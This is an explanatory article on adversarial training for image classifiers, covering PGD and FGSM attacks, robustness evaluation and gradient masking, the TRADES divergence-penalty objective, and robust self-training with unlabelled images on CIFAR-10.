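# Adversarial training objectives beyond standard projected gradient descent

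## What is standard adversarial training, and which parts of it can be changed?

Adversarial training is a way to make a neural network harder to fool. An algorithm slightly alters each training input so that the network does badly on it, and the network learns from the altered input instead of the original. The method grew out of work on image classifiers, which can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that looks the same to the human eye. Such a copy is an adversarial example, meaning an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong.

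*Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, by Bai, Luo and colleagues, traces adversarial training to game-theoretic papers from 2004 and 2005. About a decade later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues applied it to neural networks by training on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs, but their search for each adversarial input was too slow for regular use. The version that most researchers now treat as the baseline dates from 2017. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter each input in several small steps that raise the network's loss, and it trains only on the altered inputs.

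### The classifier and its loss

A classifier takes an input $x$, which for an image is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one raw score per class. These scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$ are the logits. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

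Training needs a quantity that gradients can reduce. The error rate will not do, because it jumps when a prediction flips and stays flat everywhere else. A surrogate loss is a smooth quantity that stands in for it, and the usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Each step of ordinary training has a forward pass, which computes the loss on a batch of inputs, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights $\theta$. The weights then change slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. Most attacks on classifiers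 start from this gradient.

### Threat models

A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make. Usually this set contains every perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ in a given norm, so the perturbed inputs form a ball around the original. Under the L-infinity norm, each pixel value may move by up to $\epsilon$, independently of the others. The L2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. The perturbed image's pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Researchers normally assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and weights.

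The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. This means each colour value may shift by up to eight of its 255 brightness levels. The common L2 budget on the same images is 0.5. By comparison, moving all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 produces a change of L2 length 1.74. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that researchers choose these limits so that no allowed change should alter an image's true label. They also call robustness to such small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, since real attackers have other options.

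### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. With $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The part inside the brackets is the inner maximisation, the search for the perturbation that most increases the loss on one example. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under the perturbations found by that search. If the whole expression were near zero, almost no allowed perturbation could fool the network. But a deep network's loss, as a function of the pixels, has many separate peaks, and nobody knows how to find the highest one reliably.

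PGD is an approximate answer. For an L-infinity ball, one round of PGD training goes as follows.

1. Start at a random point in the ball, by adding to each pixel value a number drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the cross-entropy at the current point and its gradient with respect to the pixels. Keep only the sign of each entry and move each pixel by a step size $\alpha$ in that direction.
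3. Project back into the allowed set: clip any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, and clip everything to the range 0 to 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps $K$ times.
5. Hold the perturbed inputs fixed and take one ordinary training step on the weights, using the loss on those inputs.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the projection, the attack step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

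Under an L-infinity constraint, the step uses the sign of the gradient because the constraint limits each pixel separately, so a pixel with a small gradient can move as far as one with a large gradient without restricting the others. Under an L2 constraint, the step follows the gradient's direction, and the projection scales the perturbation down if its norm exceeds the limit.

To test whether PGD gets close to the worst-case loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and compared the final losses. The local maxima it found were far apart but had similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiment does not rule out an isolated, higher maximum that gradient steps rarely reach.

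The weight update in the last step also needs justification, because it ignores that the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem shows that, for a continuously differentiable loss, the gradient at the inner maximum is still a descent direction for the whole objective. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, the loss on attacked inputs still fell steadily during training.

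Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against a seven-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by two brightness levels per step and by at most eight in total. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under the same seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step one. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned to predict one class for every image, although ordinary training gave them a usable classifier.

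### FGSM and a worked example

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step case. It starts at the clean input and takes a single step of full size:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. For a linear classifier, the inner maximisation has a closed-form solution, which FGSM computes exactly.

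With two classes labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a linear classifier predicts the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The margin $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive when the prediction is right, and the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, equals $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$. An L-infinity attacker lowers the margin most by moving every coordinate by $\epsilon$, against the sign of its weight if $y = +1$ and along it if $y = -1$. Each coordinate's move lowers the margin by $\epsilon |w_i|$, so the margin falls by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$ in total, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights.

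Let $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$, $x = (0.4, 0.3)$ and $y = +1$. The margin is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ and the loss is about 0.47. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ the worst perturbation is $(-0.1, +0.1)$, which moves the input to $(0.3, 0.4)$. The margin drops by $0.1 \times 3$ to 0.2, and the loss rises to about 0.60. PGD with enough steps would end at the same corner of the square, because the gradient's sign never changes. At $\epsilon = 0.2$ the margin would be $-0.1$, so the classifier would misclassify the perturbed input.

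The same example also shows the outer minimisation. The weights $(1.25, 0)$ give this input the same margin of 0.5 and so the same ordinary loss. But their absolute sum is only 1.25, so the attack leaves a margin of 0.375 and a loss of 0.52. On this example, moving from the first set of weights to the second therefore lowers the adversarial loss but not the ordinary loss. The effect resembles a penalty on large weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues stress that this penalty sits inside the loss, so it fades once the classifier is confident. At a clean margin of 5, the same attack on the original weights raises the loss only from 0.007 to 0.009.

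This gets much worse as the number of inputs grows. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the shift is $\epsilon m n$, which is about $96m$ for a CIFAR-10 image at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised its error to 99%.

Deep networks are only roughly linear near an input, so one large step can miss the perturbation that most increases the loss. Training a network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM inputs cut its error on FGSM examples of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but such gains can vanish against a multi-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM inputs with a large perturbation budget overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. FGSM was a reasonable substitute for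 PGD with a small budget, where the loss is close to linear across the ball of allowed perturbations.

### What it costs

Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each. PGD training with $K$ steps therefore takes $K + 1$ forward-backward passes per batch, while ordinary training takes one. FGSM training takes two, the seven-step CIFAR-10 recipe takes eight, and the forty-step recipe that Mądry and colleagues used for handwritten digits takes 41. Bai and colleagues report that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, which is consistent with these counts. The extra passes multiply the computation that the network and dataset already require. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that the largest CIFAR-10 run used 500 million training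 samples, most of them synthetic, and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

### The parts that can be changed

The min-max formula uses one loss $L$ for two jobs, and nothing forces that choice. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, write the general algorithm with separate slots for the attack's loss and the training loss. In the same spirit, the objective can be split in two:

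$$\min_\theta \sum_i c_i \, L_{\text{train}}(\theta, x_i, \delta_i, y_i), \qquad \delta_i \approx \arg\max_{\delta \in S} L_{\text{attack}}(\theta, x_i, \delta, y_i)$$

PGD training is the special case in which both losses are cross-entropy on the perturbed input, all the weights $c_i$ are equal, and the approximation ($\approx$) consists of $K$ signed gradient steps. Five parts of this setup can be changed.

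- **The quantity the attacker maximises.** Cross-entropy is one option. Another is the gap between the largest wrong logit and the correct one, which bears directly on whether the prediction flips.
- **The loss the model minimises.** The half-clean, half-FGSM mixture of Goodfellow and colleagues was an early variant. TRADES, the best-known later one, adds to the clean loss a penalty on the difference between clean and attacked predictions.
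- **The weight each example gets.** A plain average counts an image the network can barely classify the same as one it finds easy.
- **The search method.** The starting point, step size and number of steps are all adjustable, and since the search accounts for $K$ of the $K + 1$ passes, most savings have to come from here.
- **The place where the perturbation enters.** It can go into a hidden layer, into the vectors that represent words in a language model, or into the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues already tried hidden layers and met an obstacle: where nothing capped the size of the activations, the network learned to make them very large, so that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

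The threat model $S$ can also change, for instance to include several norms at once, but that changes the problem as well as how it is solved. A single method often makes several of these changes. Zhao and colleagues also list data augmentation, label smoothing and the learning-rate schedule as parts that can be changed, and any of these can affect robustness without a new objective.

### How researchers test robustness, and how tests mislead

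Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a stronger attack may lower. A reported robust accuracy therefore means little unless the attack is named.

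PGD-20, which runs twenty steps of PGD on cross-entropy, is a common quick test, but its results depend on settings such as step size and the number of restarts. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used a step size of $\epsilon/4$ and three random restarts, and counted an image as robust only if all three attacks failed. In the same experiments, on small images of clothing, the attack's average loss curves were a poor guide to robustness, because they looked alike for adversarially trained models with quite different robust accuracies.

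The larger danger is gradient masking, apparent robustness that arises because a model's gradients mislead the attack. The adversarial examples are still there, and a search that follows the gradient fails to find them. Cross-entropy is prone to this. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \left(\nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

and every term shrinks to nothing as $p_y$ approaches 1, because the other probabilities $p_k$ then approach 0. Take the logits 2, 1 and 0 from earlier and multiply them all by a thousand. No prediction changes anywhere, but the probability of the first class now rounds to exactly 1 in computer arithmetic, the gradient is exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. This can happen without any intent to deceive. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marks on ballots, found zero gradients in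 ordinary trained models simply because they were so confident.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using attacks adapted to each. They also examined PGD training and found no sign of masking in it.

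They also listed symptoms of masking: one-step attacks beat many-step ones, attackers who see only the outputs beat those who see the weights, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses, and attack success does not grow with the budget or does not reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. Papers on new defences now often include checks for these symptoms. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as the number of PGD steps rises from 1 to 200 and as the budget grows from 2/255 to 64/255. Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them, since masking need not produce every symptom.

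*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that replaced much of this case-by-case work. Two are versions of PGD that shrink the step size when progress stalls. One of these maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a common factor leaves this ratio unchanged, so the thousandfold trick above has no effect on it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

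Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models with deterministic predictions and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. For a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues, accuracy fell from 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack alone to 0% under the full ensemble. The PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which is a major reason it remains the baseline.

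AutoAttack is now the default test, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity track, the most robust of which reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. On average, the models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random predictions or an optimisation loop at test time, because these features can defeat standard attacks without making a model robust. Randomised models need a separate version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over many runs, and Habibi and colleagues caution against comparing its scores directly with the leaderboard's.

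Even a model that satisfies these rules can appear more robust than it is. Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy for such a model, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Much of that drop came from the gradient-free Square Attack, and when Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 restarts, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond the gradient-based attacks.

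## How does TRADES use a divergence penalty to trade accuracy for robustness?

PGD training computes its loss only on attacked inputs, so its objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) adds this setting. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's errors under attack into two kinds and gives each its own term in the loss, with a coefficient to balance them.

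### Natural error and boundary error

Take a classifier with two classes, $-1$ and $+1$, that predicts the sign of a score $f(x)$. An attacker who can move an input by up to $\epsilon$ succeeds in two situations. Either the classifier already gets the clean input wrong, or it gets the clean input right but its decision boundary, where $f = 0$, lies within $\epsilon$ of that input. The probability of the first situation is the natural error and the probability of the second is the boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so the two add up to the robust error:

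$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The same split works with more classes. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested had 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its natural error was therefore 12.9% and its boundary error at least 43.1%.

Lowering a classifier's natural error can raise its robust error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are spread evenly over the line from 0 to 1, which is cut into stripes of width $\epsilon$ with labels alternating between $-1$ and $+1$. The Bayes classifier, the best possible on clean inputs, labels every stripe correctly, so its natural error is 0%. But every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers $+1$ has a natural error of 50%. Its robust error is also 50%, lower than the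 Bayes classifier's, because it has no decision boundary for an attacker to cross.

In this example, the attacker's move also changes the true label. Image threat models are meant to exclude such moves, so the example proves that the two errors can conflict but doesn't show that they do on CIFAR-10.

### The upper bound

To train against both errors, Zhang and colleagues looked for smooth surrogates that are never smaller than the errors themselves. Let $\phi$ be a surrogate loss for two classes, such as the hinge loss $\phi(a) = \max(0, 1-a)$, and let $R_\phi(f)$ be the average of $\phi(f(x)\,y)$ over clean inputs. A star marks the lowest value that any classifier can reach. Their theorem is

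$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\!\left(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\right) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'} \phi\!\left(\frac{f(x')\,f(x)}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

where $x'$ ranges over the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$. The left side is the amount by which the robust error exceeds the best possible natural error. The first term on the right measures how far the clean loss is from its minimum, rescaled by a function $\psi$ that depends on the choice of $\phi$. For the hinge loss, $\psi$ changes nothing. The second term is the average worst-case loss when the classifier's own clean score takes the place of the label.

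The theorem holds for any data distribution, any measurable score function and any positive $\lambda$. It assumes two classes and a non-negative, classification-calibrated loss with $\phi(0) \ge 1$. A loss is classification-calibrated if, wherever one label is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign has a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. The hinge loss and the logistic loss with base-2 logarithms both meet these conditions.

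The proof bounds the two errors separately. For the natural error, it uses a 2006 result by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe on calibrated losses. For the boundary error, if an input lies near the boundary, some $x'$ in its ball has a score of the opposite sign, so $f(x')f(x)$ is negative and $\phi$ is at least 1 there for the usual losses. The largest value of $\phi$ in each input's ball, averaged over all inputs, is therefore at least the share of inputs near the boundary.

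Zhang and colleagues also proved that no general bound of this form can be tighter, because for some distributions and classifiers the two sides come arbitrarily close. When they trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides differed by only 0.006 to 0.007. But the robust error was itself about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice as large as the error.

The version of TRADES used on CIFAR-10 departs from the theorem in several ways. It drops $\psi^{-1}$ and moves $\lambda$ outside the loss $\phi$, so that $1/\lambda$ multiplies the second term. It also replaces $\phi$ with a divergence between probability distributions over many classes. The proof requires the penalty to be at least 1 whenever the prediction flips, but the divergence can be much smaller. For example, if the clean probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 and the attack swaps them, the prediction flips but the divergence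 is only 0.0008. Projected gradient steps may also miss the true maximum and so underestimate the second term. The theorem motivates the practical loss but does not provide guarantees for it, so the evidence that TRADES works on images comes from experiments.

### The loss and the search

Write $p(x)$ for the network's softmax probabilities on input $x$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $q$ is from another distribution $p$:

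$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value. With $\beta = 1/\lambda$, the TRADES objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{x'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big) \right]$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean input. The second penalises changes in the network's prediction on nearby inputs. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) notes that Zhang and colleagues wrote the two distributions in opposite orders in their paper and their code. The formula above follows the code.

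One training step goes as follows.

1. Compute the probabilities $p(x)$ on the clean input and hold them fixed as the target of the search.
2. Start the search at the clean input plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per pixel value.
3. Take $K$ signed gradient steps that increase the divergence between $p(x)$ and $p(x')$, and project back into the allowed set after each.
4. Hold $x'$ fixed and take one step on the weights to reduce the clean cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times the divergence.

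The noise in the second step is essential. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the attacked input is

$$\nabla_{x'} D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_k \big(p_k(x') - p_k(x)\big) \nabla_{x'} z_k(x')$$

The divergence is smallest at the clean input, $x' = x$, where every difference in the brackets is zero, so a search that started there would never move. Adding a little noise to the starting point is enough to fix this, because a signed step has full size however small the gradient is. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used a step size of 0.007 and a budget of 0.031, so the first step is already seven times the typical size of the noise. PGD on cross-entropy can start at the clean input because its target gives the true class probability 1, which softmax probabilities never match exactly.

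Each weight update changes both the clean and attacked predictions, so training can reduce the penalty by moving either one towards the other. A network that gave the same probabilities for every image would have zero penalty, much like the constant classifier in the striped example. Only the clean cross-entropy term penalizes that solution.

TRADES requires slightly more computation than PGD training with the same number of attack steps, because the weight update uses both the clean and the attacked batch. With ten steps, TRADES takes about 12 forward-backward passes per batch, plus a forward pass to compute the target, compared with 11 for PGD training.

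### A worked example

Suppose the network gives three classes the probabilities $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ on a clean image and $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ on the attacked copy, and the first class is correct. PGD training looks only at the attacked copy, where the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. For TRADES, the clean cross-entropy is $-\log 0.7 = 0.36$ and the divergence is

$$0.7 \log \frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2 \log \frac{0.2}{0.4} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.236 - 0.139 + 0 = 0.097$$

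At $\beta = 6$, the total is $0.36 + 6 \times 0.097$, or about 0.94.

Suppose a weight update makes the network less confident on the clean image, so that it outputs $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ on both the clean and attacked copies. The PGD loss stays at 0.69 because the attacked prediction has not changed. The TRADES loss falls from 0.94 to 0.69 because the divergence drops to zero, which outweighs the rise in clean cross-entropy. At $\beta = 1$, the same update would raise the TRADES loss from 0.45 to 0.69. The update lowers the loss only when $\beta$ is above about 3.5, where the gain from consistent predictions exceeds the loss of confidence on this clean image.

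### Results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network, WRN-34-10, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. At $\beta = 6$, it had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES gained 9.6 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. At $\beta = 1$, it had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, both higher than the PGD-trained model's. On handwritten digits, the two methods had nearly equal accuracy under a forty-step attack, at 96.07% and 96.01%.

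TRADES also won the defence track of a 2018 NeurIPS competition, among about 2,000 submissions. Attackers saw only the predicted labels, and the organisers scored each model by the average L2 size of the smallest perturbation that fooled it. The winning entry's average was 11.41% higher than the runner-up's.

To show the effect of $\beta$, Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at ten settings. Six of them show the pattern:

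| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As $\beta$ increases, the gains in robust accuracy shrink relative to the clean accuracy lost. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4, while going from 3 to 5 raised robust accuracy by one point and lowered clean accuracy by two. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point between $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, and robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tradeoff is smaller here because the task is easier.

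On their code page, Zhang, Yu and colleagues recommend values of $\beta$ between 1 and 10. Many papers use 6, following the original CIFAR-10 experiment, including *SORA* (2026), a paper on cheaper training attacks that uses TRADES as a baseline. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) instead fixes $\beta$ at 1, on the grounds that PGD training has no such coefficient and tuning it would give TRADES an unfair advantage. In the original experiments, switching between 1 and 6 changed robust accuracy by more than 7 points, so two papers that report results for "TRADES" may be describing quite different models.

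Stronger attacks lowered the TRADES model's accuracy below 56.61%. Zhang and colleagues published the trained network for others to attack. A thousand steps of PGD lowered its accuracy only to 56.43%, but FAB lowered it to 53.44%, AutoAttack to 53.08%, and the best attack on their list to 52.92%. The PGD-trained model scored 44.04% under AutoAttack, so the lead of TRADES shrank only from 9.6 points to 9.0. These figures compare only two training runs, however, and a wider network trained using PGD with early stopping later reached 53.42% under AutoAttack. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks the original TRADES model 67th and the original PGD-trained model 79th, far behind much larger networks trained with extra synthetic images.

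### Training on unlabelled images

The penalty compares two predictions by the same network and never uses the label, so the divergence in the worked example would still be 0.097 if the second class were the correct one. In principle, a training algorithm can therefore compute the penalty on unlabelled images, which are far easier to collect.

Carmon and colleagues turned this observation into a method called robust self-training. They first trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. This classifier is not robust, but it is accurate on clean images, so they used it to assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to 500,000 more images. Then they trained a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss. The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most images in that collection don't fit CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they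 trained a separate classifier to find those that do, and they removed any that closely resembled test images.

The resulting network had 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, a PGD attack tuned against it. The original TRADES model had 84.9% clean accuracy and 55.4% under the same attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack improved by a similar amount, from 53.08% to 59.53%. Self-training with an ordinary loss on the same images gave 96.4% clean accuracy and no robustness.

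The additional images helped almost as much with pseudo-labels as with their true labels. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, with a budget of 4/255, a network trained with TRADES on 73,000 labelled images reached 75.3% PGD accuracy. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and using their true labels instead gave 86.4%. On CIFAR-10, training on 8,000 labelled images plus the unlabelled set beat training on all 50,000 labelled images alone. Carmon and colleagues also proved, for two classes drawn from overlapping Gaussian distributions, that robust classification needs many more examples than ordinary classification but that the additional examples need no labels.

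The source of the images matters more. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) started with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images from the larger collection brought robust accuracy to 48.6%, 16.2 points above TRADES on the labelled images alone. The gain was 5.5 points larger when the unlabelled images came from CIFAR-10 itself.

It would be natural to credit these gains to the label-free penalty, but a later comparison suggests otherwise. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, compared several ways of using the same 500,000 images. Robust accuracy here is under a twenty-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255:

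| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *Labelled images only* | | |
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| *With 500,000 unlabelled images* | | |
| Consistency penalty only, no pseudo-labels | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training with PGD training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

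Applying only a consistency penalty to the unlabelled images added about one point of robust accuracy over TRADES and slightly reduced clean accuracy. Most of the benefit came from the pseudo-labels, which allow the clean term to be trained on the new images. PGD training, whose loss always requires a label, gained more from self-training than TRADES did, but TRADES remained more robust.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

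Self-training raised clean and robust accuracy together, which is hard to reconcile with the striped example. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the example is a poor model of image classification. People recognise an image before and after an imperceptible change, so an accurate and robust classifier exists, and deep networks can represent very complicated functions. They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to limited data. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and PGD training narrowed as the training set grew.

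They also explain how extra training examples with correct labels can do harm. Suppose a linear model has three weights whose true values are 1, 0 and some third number, and the training data reveal only the third. A standard fitting rule picks the smallest weights that match the data, so it sets the first two to 0. The second is then right and the first is off by 1. If we add a correct example that reveals the sum of the first two weights, which is 1, the rule sets both to 0.5. The error on the first weight halves, but the second is now off by 0.5. The test error goes up if the variance of the inputs along the second coordinate is more than three times that along the first.

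Adversarial training adds altered examples, which can increase the fit's error in directions that matter more for clean inputs. Robust self-training counteracts this by keeping the new model's predictions on unlabelled inputs close to those of an ordinarily trained model. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the clean error is no higher than that of the ordinary fit, and that the robust error equals the clean error.

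Deep networks have not reached that point. In the comparison above, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points relative to ordinary training. With self-training added to both, the gap was 4.6 points, even though ordinary training also improved, to 96.4%. That the gap narrowed with more data fits the finite-data explanation, but it does not rule out a smaller conflict between accuracy and robustness that no amount of data would remove.

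### Runs that overstate their robustness

Penalizing the difference between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images can lead to gradient masking. Training can lower the penalty by making the predictions stable around each image, or by distorting the loss surface so that the gradient search no longer finds the inputs on which the predictions differ. Researchers had already abandoned adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method with a similar penalty, partly because of gradient masking.

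*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports gradient masking in some TRADES runs. In experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and $\beta = 3$, one typical run had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another run, which differed only in its random seed, had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack alone reduced the second run's accuracy to 12.2%, a clear symptom of masking.

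A run counted as unstable if its PGD accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least 8 points. On CIFAR-100 at $\beta = 1$, every run was unstable at every batch size and learning rate tested. At $\beta = 3$ with a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable with batches of 128 images, seven of ten with batches of 256, and none with batches of 512. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 also removed the instability at $\beta = 3$. At $\beta = 6$, no setting produced more than one unstable run in ten. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at $\beta = 1$ and none at 3 or 6.

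Most of these experiments kept the learning rate constant, whereas standard recipes lower it during training. When the learning rate was lowered on CIFAR-100, all three runs at $\beta = 3$ were stable, but the three at $\beta = 1$ were still unstable, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. Reporting results under a gradient-free attack is therefore especially useful when $\beta$ is fixed at 1 for a fair comparison with PGD training.

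The original CIFAR-10 model shows no sign of the problem. Croce and Hein's gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy to 55.28%, further than Square Attack did (59.43%), as expected when gradients are informative. Li and colleagues still conclude that researchers should not fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline for problems with many classes.

Their measurements during training suggest that the divergence term causes the instability. When a run became unstable, the gradient of the divergence with respect to the weights spiked in several batches, while the gradient of the clean cross-entropy stayed steady. In some epochs, training accuracy was even higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which means the attack had stopped working.

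To detect this, Li and colleagues track how far each attack is from converging. Let $g$ be the gradient of cross-entropy at the attack's final point $x^K$, and $x$ the clean input. For an L-infinity ball, the measure is

$$\epsilon \|g\|_1 - \langle x^K - x,\; g \rangle$$

To a linear approximation, this is how much more the loss would rise if the attack moved from where it stopped to the best point in the ball. It stays near zero in healthy runs and jumps when masking begins, even though PGD accuracy barely changes.

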